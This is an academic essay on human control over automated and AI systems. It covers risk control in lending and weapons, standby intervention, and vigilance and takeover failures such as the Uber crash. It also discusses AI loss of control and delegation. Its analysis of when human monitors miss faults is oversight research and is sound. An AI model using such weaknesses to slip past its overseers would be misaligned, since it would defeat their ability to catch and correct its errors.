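This kind of control is also very easy to have. In *Responsibility Before Freedom*, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) imagine someone who goes on holiday knowing that a criminal might mug them. The example is meant as an objection to a different proposal, that people who knowingly take a risk are responsible for what follows. But the traveller also meets all three clauses for the outcome "I go on holiday, and somebody mugs me or nobody does", even though nobody would say that the traveller controls street crime.

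In Random Killing, the killer's machine always kills one of the two people. That is a definite result, which follows if he operates the machine and not otherwise. The order in Command 2, by contrast, does not guarantee any bombing, so the comparison supports less than Himmelreich needs if the aim is to show control over what the weapon does.

In Himmelreich's defence, the deployment order matters because without it the weapon could not hit anyone in the region. The commander could have made sure that it bombed nothing by keeping it on the ground, which Rescher called negative control. That may be enough for Himmelreich to show that a lack of control does not excuse the commander from answering for the risk. But it is only on-off control, like the museum caretaker's control over the lamp.

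Most commanders can do more than this. As Oimann points out, they would still decide where, when, how and against whom a weapon operates. Suppose one order makes the weapon almost certain to destroy at least one tank, and another makes it almost certain to destroy none. The commander then controls whether it destroys a tank, although not which one. Destroying at least one tank is a general outcome, but unlike "some target or none", it might not happen after the commander deploys the weapon. If general outcomes of this kind depend on the overseer's choice, the overseer controls part of the process and not just the decision to start it.

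### A lending system with two settings

A bank uses an automated system to decide on loans. An overseer chooses the system's setting but never sees an individual application. Of the applicants who would repay, the system wrongly refuses about 2% at its first setting and about 5% at its second. The bank has a reason to consider the second setting because it also refuses more of the applicants who would not repay.

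If errors are independent, the system wrongly refuses an average of 20 sound applicants per batch of 1,000 at the first setting and 50 at the second. The standard deviations are √(1000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4 and √(1000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9. The system makes fewer than 35 wrong refusals in all but about one in 750 batches at the first setting, but in only about one in 100 at the second.

This is not quite "all relevantly similar situations", but Himmelreich allows a closely equivalent definition that uses probabilities. Under that definition, the overseer controls whether there are fewer than 35 wrong refusals. This outcome also depends on what the system does, since the system could run without it occurring.

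No single refusal depends on the setting in this way. Ana, a sound applicant, gets her loan 98% of the time at the first setting and 95% of the time at the second. An overseer who picks the first setting can be fairly confident that she will get the loan, but she would probably have got it at the second setting too. Neither setting makes a refusal likely.

Matthias anticipated an answer based on statistics and rejected it in a footnote. He writes that 97% of elevators running within 1% of their best performance is no guarantee against errors, and so does not help with the question of responsibility. He is right about the executive on the 34th floor and about Ana. But somebody may also have to answer for the number of errors, and another of Matthias's examples shows people controlling what kind of errors a machine makes. The designers of a system that diagnoses lung cancer from images of cells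 chose to accept more false alarms so that it would be very unlikely to miss a cancer, although they could not choose which healthy patients would get a false alarm.

### When the total depends on the setting

The lending figures rely on the assumption that errors are independent. Sound applicants might instead come from 20 employers, 50 from each, and the system might misread an employer's payslips and refuse all 50 together. Or a faulty data feed might occasionally make it refuse all 1,000. Ana's own risk can be 2% or 5% in each of these cases, but the chance of fewer than 35 wrong refusals is very different:

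| How the system makes its errors | First setting (2%) | Second setting (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, one applicant at a time | 99.9% | 0.9% |
| 50 applicants at a time | 67% | 36% |
| All 1,000 at once | 98% | 95% |

In the second row the overseer influences the total but does not control it reliably. In the last row the choice of setting hardly affects whether there are fewer than 35 wrong refusals. So an overseer who knows only the average error rate doesn't know how much control the setting gives. Many users of AI systems are in this position, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake on similar cases.

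The last row also describes a commander who sends a weapon on a single mission. If the commander can set the risk of an unlawful attack at 2% or 5%, the mission ends without one 98% or 95% of the time, and nobody could tell from such a mission which setting the commander had chosen. If errors are independent, an observer could identify the bank's choice about 99 times in 100 from the number of wrong refusals among 1,000 sound applicants. Similarly, an army that flew 1,000 such missions could control roughly how many unlawful attacks occurred, although no commander controlled whether a given mission ended in one.

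So controlling a risk can mean controlling only the size of a chance, or controlling a result as well. The commander on a single mission controls only the chance of an unlawful attack, which is a fact about how the process starts. The bank's overseer also controls a result of the process, because the chances add up to a fairly definite total. Control over the chance is enough for Himmelreich's argument about responsibility, since a commander who chose 5% without a good reason has something to answer for even if nothing goes wrong. Controlling the process requires control over a result. Himmelreich leaves open how improbable a particular outcome can be and still belong to the general outcome that a person controls. This matters more for "some target or none", which covers even the most bizarre accident, than for a total such as "fewer than 35", which doesn't specify any particular error.

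### What the total leaves out

Some philosophers think that a low enough error rate resolves the question of responsibility. Oimann reports that Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare autonomous weapons to bridges. Engineers have to build a bridge to a certain standard, but if a once-in-a-century storm destroys it, perhaps nobody is responsible for the deaths. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, likewise hold that such machines can cause harm for which nobody is to blame, and that what matters is building them so that the risk is morally acceptable.

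Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than average gets no "moral discount" and is still responsible if he wrongs somebody. The comparison is not exact, because the employee makes each decision himself and could have made this one differently, while the bank's overseer made only one decision about all of them. But the objection does show that Ana would lack an explanation of her own case if the system refused her. The overseer could tell her why the bank accepts a 2% error rate, but that would not explain why she was among the 2%. To control her case, somebody at the bank would have to be able to review it and change the decision.

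To control the total, the overseer must also know which setting produces which rate. This is harder for a bank than for the owner of a thermostat, who can look at a thermometer, because a bank never sees whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. One way to find out is to lend to a random sample of applicants the system would refuse and count how many repay. Without such a check, the labels "2%" and "5%" could become wrong as the applicants change, and the overseer would not notice.

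With such checks, a bank may gain control by automating. Van de Poel and Sand, in *Responsibility beyond Control*, mention the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's argument that people use autonomous technologies to gain more control. Before automating, the bank's manager might have employed 20 loan officers with different habits. She could have overruled any of their decisions, but she could not have set their combined rate of wrong refusals at 2%. If she now sets that rate and leaves every application to the system, she has more control over how many sound applicants the bank turns away, but less over the decision on each one.

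## Control by standing ready to intervene

Suppose a bank leaves its loan decisions to an automated system, but each refusal appears on a reviewer's screen and becomes final after an hour unless she reverses it. In a year, she has never reversed one. If she read every refusal and agreed with it, it seems natural to say that she had control over the refusals, yet the bank's records would look the same if she had read none of them. Any control she had lay in what she would have done if she had thought a refusal was wrong.

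### Frankfurt's coasting car

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes a car coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction and never intervenes. Frankfurt holds that the car still moves under the driver's guidance, because the driver was "prepared to intervene if necessary" and could have done so more or less effectively. Di Nucci, who quotes this passage in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, takes guidance to be a form of control that can be entirely passive, though it requires the ability to intervene.

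Frankfurt asked what makes a bodily movement an action. On the usual view, which goes back to Donald Davidson, a movement is an action if the right beliefs and desires cause it. Frankfurt objected that they can also cause a movement by accident, as when a climber's thought of dropping his partner makes his hand shake. He proposed looking at the movement while it happens. On his account, it is purposive if some mechanism stands ready to compensate for forces that would push it off course, and it is an action if the guidance is the person's own.

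That account of purposive behaviour would also fit a thermostat. On a mild evening, a thermostat may switch nothing for hours because the room is already warm enough. If inactivity ruled out control, the thermostat would stop controlling the temperature whenever the room was warm enough.

Standby control comes in degrees, which is one reply to the objection that readiness is too easy to have. Few people would say that a passenger is controlling the car because she is prepared to grab the wheel if the driver faints. She does have a little standby control, over whether the car leaves the road after a faint, but that is only one of the many things that could go wrong. The driver has much more, because he would respond to a gust, a bend, or a change of mind about where to go.

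In an earlier paper, published in 1969, Frankfurt describes a man called Black who wants Jones to kill Smith. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, and will manipulate Jones's brain if Jones is about to decide against the killing. Jones decides to kill Smith for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Frankfurt used the case to argue that people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. Di Nucci argues that this conflicts with Frankfurt's later paper. If Black had manipulated Jones's brain, Black would have been guiding what Jones did, so the killing would not have been Jones's action, and it would be false that Jones would have killed Smith either way.

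A footnote in Di Nucci's paper is more relevant to overseers. On the guidance view, Black seems to take part even when Jones acts alone, because Black can still correct or inhibit what Jones does. This sounds wrong if it means that Black killed Smith, but right if it means that Black controlled *whether* Jones killed Smith, since Black would have made sure Jones did so whatever Jones was inclined to do. Jones could still determine how and why he did it.

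Di Nucci also considers a version in which Black intervenes only briefly. If Jones is about to miss an exit on the motorway, Black grabs the wheel long enough to put the car on the right road, and Jones drives the rest of the way. Most human overseers of machines expect to work like this, taking control to correct the course and then handing it back.

### Guidance control and regulative control

John Martin Fischer, partly in work with Mark Ravizza, distinguishes two kinds of control that usually occur together. In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, Fischer (1997) imagines turning a working car to the right. The driver has *guidance control* because he guides the car to the right, and *regulative control* because he could have guided it to the left. If the steering had a hidden fault, the car might have gone right in the same way even if he had tried to turn it elsewhere. But he only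 tries to turn right, so the fault doesn't affect the journey. He then has guidance control without regulative control, which Fischer describes as controlling the car without having control *over* it.

Fischer and Ravizza hold that guidance control is all the control that moral responsibility requires. Dennett's and Himmelreich's definitions are closer to regulative control, since both depend on what would happen if the person chose differently.

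In a footnote, Fischer replaces the faulty steering with a driving instructor who has dual controls and would have made the car go right if the learner had shown any sign of turning elsewhere. Fischer remarks that this version has the same implications as the faulty steering. That is true of the learner, who guides the car in both versions and could not have sent it anywhere else. However, the versions differ in who controls the car. Nobody can make it go left when the steering is faulty, but the instructor can, at least if the instructor's controls include a steering wheel. In that case, the learner lacks regulative control only because the instructor has it.

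Like an overseer who never acts, the instructor can change the car's direction but does not. Fischer would presumably deny him guidance control, since he does not actually steer. Frankfurt would say he guides the car by being ready to intervene, so the two philosophers use "guidance" differently. For most purposes it is enough to say that the learner steered the car to the right and the instructor could have prevented it.

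### Pettit's virtual control

Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, describes something similar in people's motives. Economists often explain behaviour by self-interest, although people mostly seem to act from habit, friendship or a sense of what others expect. Pettit suggests that self-interest can control behaviour without being active, which he calls *virtual* control. People follow habit until it threatens to seriously harm their interests, when "alarm bells" ring and they start to think about their own advantage. For example, someone does a friend a routine favour without calculating, but would start calculating if the favour became ruinous.

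The model for this kind of control is a ball that rolls in a straight line between two rows of posts. The posts never touch the ball, but if something knocked it sideways, they would damp the blow or return the ball to its path. They explain why the ball would still roll straight under a range of disturbances, which Pettit calls the resilience of the pattern. The laws of motion, not the posts, explain why it started to roll straight and why it continues to. In other writings, Pettit uses the example of a cowboy who lets the cattle find their own way and rides in only when some stray.

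The same distinction applies to an automated car. The lane-keeping system explains why the car stayed in its lane for the past hour, while the driver, if he was watching, explains why it would have stayed there even if the system had failed. These explanations answer different questions, so crediting the system does not mean denying credit to the driver.

Still, resilience alone is not control. The posts can only keep the ball on one line, whatever anybody wants, so they do not satisfy Dennett's definition. The cowboy does satisfy it, within the range of places he can drive the cattle, because he has a destination for the herd and can change it.

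In *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*, Hindriks (2021) doubts that the standby cause is idle in Pettit's examples. In one, a golf club member considers leaving when the fees rise, remembers how useful the club is for meeting business contacts, and stays. Pettit holds that self-interest takes control at that point. Hindriks replies that people commonly compare fees before they join, so self-interest was probably at work from the beginning. He also objects that Pettit's theory allows only one factor to explain a person's behaviour at a time, although rules and self-interest often work together.

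An overseer can affect a process without intervening in it. A learner may brake early because the instructor is in the next seat, and cattle may keep away from the side where the cowboy is riding. So an overseer who never intervenes may still have made a difference. This applies only where the subsystem responds to being watched. A thermostat works the same way whether or not its owner is home, so her readiness to turn the dial has no effect until she turns it.

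### Four conditions for standby control

Frankfurt requires the driver to be prepared to intervene and in a position to do so. For an overseer of a machine, it helps to divide this further. She has standby control over a process if, whenever it was about to leave the course she wants, she would:

- notice this;
- have enough time left to act;
- have a means of acting that works;
- use it.

Fischer discusses several cases in which someone fails to act and one condition is not met. Sam promises to look after a child but forgets, so he does not notice that it is time to go. John sees a child struggling in the sea and decides not to bother with a rescue, but the child drowns one second later, so John would not have had time to help. A forest ranger believes he could stop a fire by burning the timber in its path, but his fuel tank has leaked and his matches are in a puddle. A second ranger has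 fuel and dry matches, but fanatical environmentalists have hired a neurologist who would make him decide against using them if he began to seriously consider it.

These cases come from a debate about responsibility. Fischer thinks that the second ranger may be responsible for not stopping the fire and that the first is not. But the two do not differ in their control over the fire, since neither would have stopped it. The first ranger's case also shows that people can be wrong about whether they have standby control. He thinks he is choosing to let the fire burn, and he would have discovered his mistake only by striking a match.

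An overseer can meet the last condition without intervening, as Frankfurt's driver does when he leaves the car alone because he likes where it is going. She does not meet it if she wants the process to change course but does nothing, perhaps because she assumes the machine knows better or expects a reprimand for stopping it needlessly.

All four conditions have to hold on the same occasion, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose an overseer notices 90% of the faults in a process. Of those she notices, 80% leave her enough time to act, and the means she has works in 95% of the cases where she has time. If she never hesitates to use it, she stops

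0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 0.68

or about 68% of the faults. None of the three figures looks alarming alone, but together they let almost a third of the faults through. To stop 95% of faults with four conditions that are equally likely to hold, each would have to hold nearly 99% of the time.

By the same calculation, giving the overseer enough time in every case would raise the share of faults stopped from 68% to about 86%, while a perfect stop button would raise it only to 72%. Adding a second, equally capable overseer would raise it to about 78%, assuming that both run short of time on the same occasions but their other failures are independent. They would stop 90% if all their failures were independent, but a fault that happens too fast for one person is usually too fast for two.

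### Preventing and steering

Most driving-school cars give the instructor a brake but no second steering wheel, so the instructor can prevent a collision at a junction but cannot make the learner turn left. Fischer (1999), in *Responsibility and Self-Expression*, quotes the philosopher Keith Wyma's childhood memory of a similar case. When Wyma first rode a bicycle without training wheels, his father ran beside him with his arms around him, ready to catch him but not holding him. Wyma wondered whether he had really ridden on his own and decided he had, because he could have faltered but did not. His father controlled whether he fell over, but it does not follow that his father controlled how fast he pedalled or whether he pedalled at all.

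Rescher calls the father's power over falls negative control. In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham worked out how far such power extends in processes made up of separate events, such as a machine starting, finishing a job or breaking down. Their supervisor watches the events but cannot make any of them happen, and it can forbid only some of them. An operator, for example, can forbid a machine to start but not to overheat.

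Let *L* be the set of all sequences of events that the process can produce, and let *K* be the sequences that satisfy some requirement throughout. Let *U* be the events that nobody can forbid. The supervisor can enforce the requirement exactly when

*KU* ∩ *L* ⊆ *K*

where *KU* contains every sequence made by taking one from *K* and adding one event from *U*. In words, if everything has gone well so far and an unforbiddable event is possible next, then things must still be well after that event. Ramadge and Wonham call such a requirement *controllable*, which is a different property from the one that Kalman's rank test detects.

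Suppose a machine has three events: "start", "finish" and "overheat". The supervisor can forbid only "start", and the requirement is that the machine never overheats. The sequence consisting of "start" alone satisfies the requirement, but "overheat" can come next, and the supervisor cannot forbid it. The supervisor can therefore enforce the requirement only by forbidding "start", which leaves the machine idle forever.

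Ramadge and Wonham proved that there is always a largest part of a requirement that the supervisor can enforce, though this may be very little, as with the idle machine, or nothing. Changing the process can enlarge this part. Suppose the machine is changed so that it can overheat only during a third run without a rest. The supervisor still cannot forbid overheating itself, but can prevent it without keeping the machine idle, by allowing two runs and then forbidding "start" until the machine has cooled.

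A driving instructor's brake is most useful when danger follows something that the brake can stop. It is little use on ice, where it can't keep a skidding car out of the ditch. An instructor with only a brake would have to refuse to set out on icy roads, just as the supervisor refuses to start the machine.

Someone who can only reject options can sometimes still determine the outcome. If a car must keep moving and the road divides into three, a person who can forbid two of the turnings decides which one it takes. Similarly, a customer can reject one coat after another until the shop assistant brings the one she wants. This works only if the process keeps offering alternatives and the wanted one is among them. If the assistant runs out of coats first, the customer has avoided buying coats she didn't want but still doesn't have the one she did. The reviewer at the bank has more control, because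 she can reverse a refusal and so produce a loan. If she could only block loans, she could stop the bank from lending to bad risks but could not get Ana her money.

The theory describes a supervisor that observes every relevant event and responds at once, so it sets an upper limit on what a veto can achieve. A human overseer achieves less, and how much less depends on what the system does when she responds late. Levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan's scale, approval and time-limited veto, let her block the same actions. But if she is away, a computer that needs her approval waits, while one that only allows her a veto carries out every action it proposed once the time limit passes. Requiring approval loses this advantage if she approves every request without reading it.

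### Whether human monitors meet the conditions

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are poor at watching for rare events. Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a blank clock face in steps, and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter later in the two-hour session. The volunteers had nothing else to do, so an overseer who also has email to answer would probably miss more.

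Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argues that designers of industrial systems who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can, and leave people the tasks they have not worked out how to automate. One of these tasks is to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge pointed out that even a highly motivated person can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. An operator who seldom runs the plant by hand also loses the skill to do so, and usually has to take over when something is wrong and the job is harder than normal. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is in a weak position to check its decisions.

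The US Army's experience in air defence was similar. Hawley and colleagues wrote in 2005 that moving operators from manual to supervisory control causes two kinds of problems, loss of situational awareness and decay of skill. They adopt Mica Endsley's definition of situational awareness, which requires an operator to perceive the things around the system, understand what they mean, and predict what they will do next. So noticing a fault takes more than looking at the screen. For example, an operator who sees a track but accepts the system's wrong label for it has perceived the aircraft without understanding that it is friendly.

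*The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* compares the operator's job to supervising a talented assistant. Before deciding whether to help, the operator has to estimate the state of the system and judge whether it needs additional human skill. A driver who has been steering already knows the car's speed, the curve of the road and what is in the mirror, but one who has been sitting back has to work these out first, which leaves less time to act.

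The conditions failed together in the 2018 crash of an Uber test car, which the US National Transportation Safety Board reported on in 2019. The car was travelling at about 45 mph at night in Tempe, Arizona, when a woman crossed the road pushing a bicycle. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, never as a pedestrian, and failed to predict her path. It detected the danger about 1.2 seconds before the impact. Its designers had programmed it to wait one second then, to avoid braking hard for false alarms, so it sounded a warning only 0.2 seconds before the car hit her. The safety driver had spent about a third of the trip looking at her phone, and looked up roughly a second before the impact.

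At 45 mph the car covered about 20 metres per second. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second per second, the car needs about 59 metres to stop, so the driver would have had to notice the pedestrian about three seconds before the car reached her. The warning came when the car was four metres from the pedestrian. The Board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages.

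An attentive safety driver would have had standby control over this collision until about three seconds before it, because there was time to act and the brake and steering wheel worked. This driver did not have that control while she was looking at her phone, because she would not have noticed that she needed to use it. Uber could truthfully have said that a human was able to stop the car, but only in the sense that the car had the equipment for it.

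Experiments have measured how long drivers need to take over from automation. Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) put 32 people in a driving simulator and warned them either five or seven seconds before the car reached an obstacle. With the shorter warning, drivers decided faster but responded less well. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take over at 70 mph when there was no emergency, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

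The range in the second experiment matters more than any average, because a ten-second warning is ample for a driver who needs two seconds but too short for one who needs 25. Some of the slow drivers would no doubt have hurried in an emergency, but the first experiment suggests that hurrying has a downside. Getting a hand on the wheel within two seconds is also weak evidence of standby control if the driver does not yet know which way to turn it. The third condition requires a means of intervening that this overseer can use effectively at that moment.

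### Better alerts, more training, slower processes

Defenders of human monitoring can reply that these are failures of design. Uber could have let its system brake at once and kept a second person in the car. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) analysed 129 studies of takeovers and found that drivers responded faster when the warning was a sound or a vibration, when they were not holding a device, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. A designer or an employer can influence all of these conditions.

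An alert helps an overseer notice a fault only if the machine can detect it. Suppose an overseer notices 90% of faults without alerts. She is then given an alert that sounds for 70% of faults, and she notices 99% of those. If she keeps watching as carefully as before, she still notices 90% of the rest, and her overall rate rises to 96%. But if she comes to rely on the alert and notices only half of the rest, her overall rate falls to 84%. Nearly all the faults she misses are then ones the machine has also missed, which is where a human overseer was supposed to be most useful.

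Making the alert more sensitive can help the overseer notice faults, but it also produces more false alarms. If one case in 1,000 is faulty and the alert sounds wrongly in 1% of the others, about ten of every eleven alerts are false. An overseer who has learnt this may dismiss the genuine alert along with the rest. Uber introduced its one-second delay in response to the same problem. The system had detected something in the road more than five seconds before the crash, but if it had sounded a warning for every object it could not classify, its drivers might soon have stopped looking up.

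Training and regular practice by hand help operators keep their skills. Bainbridge noticed that the more rarely a system needs a human, the less its operators learn from ordinary work, and the more its owner must spend on simulators and drills to keep them able to take over. An owner who bought the system to save money on operators may not want to pay for this. Training does much less for vigilance, since Bainbridge's half-hour limit applied even to people who were trying hard.

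Slowing the process is the surest remedy where possible. If every fault allowed enough time, the overseer in the earlier calculation would stop about 86% of them, and she could consult someone else when in doubt. A bank can hold a refusal for a day without much harm, but an air defence crew cannot delay an incoming missile, and Hawley and colleagues give the rising speed of attacks as a reason for automating engagement. The overseer of such a system can intervene earlier, by deciding where and when it may operate, as the supervisor of the overheating machine does before it starts.

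Even at the bank, a longer delay helps only if the reviewer has fewer cases per hour of work. If she receives 400 refusals in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each, whether they become final after an hour or a week. She could read a sample of them properly, but she would then have no standby control over the rest.

Nobody can tell from a year without reversals whether she is reading the refusals, but the bank could test her by adding invented applications that the system has wrongly refused and counting how many she reverses within the hour. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images. If she reversed 19 out of 20 of the invented refusals, she would have shown a good deal of control over refusals like those, even if she had never needed to change a real one.

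## Setting goals, delegating, and responding to human reasons as marks of control

The bank's reviewer has some control over refusals because she reads them and can reverse them. The bank's directors don't read or reverse refusals. They decide how much the bank should lend and what risks it should accept, hire people to arrange this, and look at the figures every quarter. Most people would still say that the directors control the bank's lending, perhaps because the directors set the goals, everyone else works on their behalf, or the bank's decisions reflect their reasons. Philosophers and AI researchers have built an account of control on each of these ideas.

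### Setting goals and reaching them

Ze Shen Chin and colleagues, in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not foregone conclusions, and to reach them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or any of a set of states, that someone wants, such as an office temperature within two degrees of 20°C.

In Dennett's definition, A controls B, but this definition names no B. A person is "in control", or in control of a particular goal. Her power over other things matters only as far as it helps her get what she wants. Chin and colleagues mention a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, and so goes hungry.

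They call whoever sets the goal an *entity* and whatever achieves it a *system*. An entity can be a person, a company or something as loose as a research community, and it can be part of its own system. For example, the United States set itself the goal of putting a man on the moon and achieved it through the Apollo programme, which employed up to 400,000 people. A thermostat is only a system, because somebody else sets its goals. An AI agent may also count as an entity if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed.

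To be in control, an entity has to meet four requirements:

- it can set goals and change them later;
- its system has a working control loop, which senses the surroundings, decides what to do and does it;
- the system has *requisite variety*, meaning enough different responses to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- the goals of the system's parts fit the overall goal well enough.

Goals have to be changeable because some attempts fail. A job applicant rejected by one employer can apply to another or, after a while, decide to retire early. This process may be slow, as when a company's managers collect figures for years before deciding to expand abroad.

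The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby introduced the idea of requisite variety, which simple counting can illustrate. Suppose the outdoor temperature can be 0, 5, 10 or 15°C, and a heater has four settings, which keep a room 5, 10, 15 or 20 degrees warmer than outdoors. A controller can hold the room at 20°C at every outdoor temperature, because one of the settings always makes up the difference. If only the 10-degree and 20-degree settings work, the controller can no longer hold a single temperature. At best, it can keep the room at 20°C on some days and 25°C on others.

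More generally, suppose *D* different disturbances can occur, the controller has *R* responses, and no response gives the same result for two different disturbances. Each response can then produce a given result for at most one disturbance, so each result can cover at most *R* disturbances, and there must be at least *D*/*R* different results. For example, four outdoor temperatures and two heater settings produce at least two room temperatures. Having enough responses does not guarantee success, since a heater's four settings might add only 1, 2, 3 and 4 degrees.

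Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do, its *intrinsic variety*, from what it will do in practice, its *effective variety*. Only effective variety helps against disturbances. If an economy program never uses the heater's top setting, the room stays at 15°C on a freezing day, although the heater could warm it to 20°C.

This distinction also explains why rules that keep the parts of a system aligned often reduce the number of disturbances the system can deal with. For example, a delivery company wants its drivers' goals to fit its own while they are at work. It can enforce this by prescribing every route, but a driver who isn't allowed to leave the route can't get around a closed road.

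### In control without controlling the machine

A delivery company assigns routes to its trucks, offers a bonus for meeting delivery targets, and finds another means of transport when bad weather closes a road. It does not steer the trucks or decide how a driver takes the parcels out. If the parcels reliably arrive on time, the company controls their delivery.

Chin and colleagues express this as a function *f*(*g*, *s*), whose value is "yes" if the goal *g* is plausible and the system *s* has a high chance of reaching it. Someone is in control of *g* if she has a system available for which the value is "yes". She can be in control of one goal but not another, even if the second is a step towards the first.

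She may also have no power over the machine that serves as *s*. A commuter doesn't control a driverless train or its timetable, but she is in control of getting to work by nine if catching the 8.15 reliably gets her there. Conversely, a developer may be able to stop and redirect an AI agent at every step and still not get a working program, because neither of them can find the fault.

People can lose control in this sense without any machine gaining it. In one of the paper's cases, a court receives a flood of fake evidence made with AI and may become unable to establish the facts. In Ashby's terms, the number of disturbances has outgrown the number of responses.

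An overseer who adopts this account will ask which of her goals she can reliably reach through the process, which is often more useful than asking whether she controls it. For example, she may be able to ensure that a piece of code works by Friday but not that a colleague will find it easy to maintain.

The main weakness of the account is that people can gain control by wanting less. Chin and colleagues count an entity as in control if it takes on only goals for which *f* gives "yes". If a tenant's heating cannot warm her flat above 18°C, she lacks control while she keeps trying for 21°C and gains it when she settles for 18°C, even though the heating has not changed. Dennett's "whichever" avoids this problem because it also covers temperatures she might have wanted.

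Chin and colleagues could reply that they count giving up at the first failure, and swapping productive goals for unproductive ones, as ways of losing control. But their definition does not determine which goals are productive. This is a practical problem for anyone who measures control by success. If a developer stops assigning her agent the tasks it fails at, her success rate will rise, but the range of things she can get done will stay the same.

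### Can anyone control a society?

The definition is broad enough to cover governments and schoolteachers as well as machines. Some theorists deny that anyone controls social systems. Watson and Brezovec, building on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, regard such systems as *autopoietic*, or self-reproducing. In their view, each system responds according to its own internal logic, so outsiders can disturb it but cannot dictate its response. Instead of control, they recommend "attunement", which means observing how the system works and shaping the conditions to which it responds.

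Chin and colleagues answer that attunement is very close to what they mean by control. The delivery company attunes itself to its drivers when it offers them a bonus instead of giving an order. They also argue that people need a word to distinguish institutions that can steer a system towards their goals from those that cannot.

They are right that control does not require giving orders. But this does not show that anyone controls a particular society, and Watson and Brezovec's point that politics is prone to sudden shifts is still a reason to doubt it. A central bank cannot order shops to hold their prices steady, but it can raise interest rates. The bank has a good deal of control over inflation if inflation then usually returns to its target and would not have done so otherwise, but little if the same rise sometimes has no effect and sometimes causes a slump.

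### Di Nucci's control paradox

People often adopt a technology to control something better, then worry that the technology is taking control away from them. In *The Control Paradox*, Di Nucci (2020) names this pattern and finds it in politics too. Citizens delegate power to representatives so that experts can govern the country, but some citizens then feel powerless, which may encourage populism.

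Di Nucci distinguishes controlling a thing from having control of it. Controlling is most naturally an activity, such as turning a steering wheel, but a person can have control while doing nothing, like the coasting driver in Frankfurt's example. A driver who switches on cruise control stops controlling the throttle but has better control of her speed than before.

On this view, people gain control of one thing by giving up control of another, so the paradox is not a contradiction. Chin and colleagues apply the paradox to managing institutions. A manager who prescribes every step to people doing complex intellectual work may prevent them from finding the best solution, and so lose control of the goal she hired them to achieve.

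*Who's Afraid of Robots?* (Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio, 2014) argues that control does not have to be direct and conscious. Fear of automation can rest on the assumption that it does. People do many things well without direct, conscious control. A skilled typist does not direct each finger and would probably type worse if she tried. The essay concludes that the difficult task is working out how much people can delegate to robots before the arrangement becomes unsustainable.

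### Delegating control and giving it up

Gentry treats delegation as one sign that a person and a device form a single controller. Di Nucci instead examines the differences between delegating, ceding and losing control.

A legal example shows the difference between delegating control and ceding it. A woman who gives her brother a power of attorney over her savings has delegated control, because she can cancel the power at any time. If she puts the savings into an irrevocable trust and makes him the trustee, she has ceded control, because she can't take them back. This is true even if he invests the money exactly as he would have under the power of attorney.

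This suggests that someone who delegates a task keeps control of it as long as she still sets its goal, can find out how it is going, and can take it back without more trouble or loss than she would accept. By this test, voters keep some control over their representatives because they can vote them out. Chin and colleagues remark that a society might no longer count as democratic if its elections were too far apart, or if nobody could remove a leader who threatened its foundations. The voters would then have ceded power they meant to delegate.

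An overseer can lose control without deciding to give it up. A company that has dismissed its bookkeepers can still cancel its accounting software, but could hardly do so in the week before its tax return is due. A developer who has accepted an AI agent's code for a year may no longer know the code base well enough to take the work back. Both could have taken the task back at the beginning, but this became too difficult at a point neither chose.

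Ceding control is sometimes sensible. Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he said until the ship had passed the Sirens. Giving up all control over the ship's course until then let him control whether he survived hearing the song. He could do this safely because he knew when the arrangement would end.

A sceptic can object that delegation shows only who chose the delegate. A patient under anaesthetic has chosen her surgeon and wants the operation, but she does not control it. In a thesis on unforeseen harms from autonomous systems, Porter argues that responsibility traces back to the people who decided to delegate, even though their control and knowledge are suspended afterwards. If this is correct, explaining why they must answer for the result does not require claiming that they kept control.

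Asking whether the delegator can take the task back gives the right result for the patient. She could have cancelled that morning, but she can't stop the surgeon during the operation, so she has ceded control until she wakes up. The objection is therefore strong against delegators who cannot step in, such as Himmelreich's commander whose weapon is out of contact. It is weaker against a developer who can read what her agent has done each hour and change its instructions, because she gives up control for at most an hour at a time.

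### Tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) notes that involving a human does not guarantee that the human is effective, especially with systems that work at a speed and scale far beyond people's own. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) laid the foundations of a philosophical theory of what makes human control meaningful.

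They start from Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) sets out a version in which control depends on the mechanism that leads a person to act. The mechanism must let her recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and lead her to act on them in some. An addict with irresistible cravings lacks this control because even excellent reasons to stop do not change what he does.

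Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from one person's mind to a whole arrangement of machines, people and institutions. Such a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- *Tracing*: at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for it.

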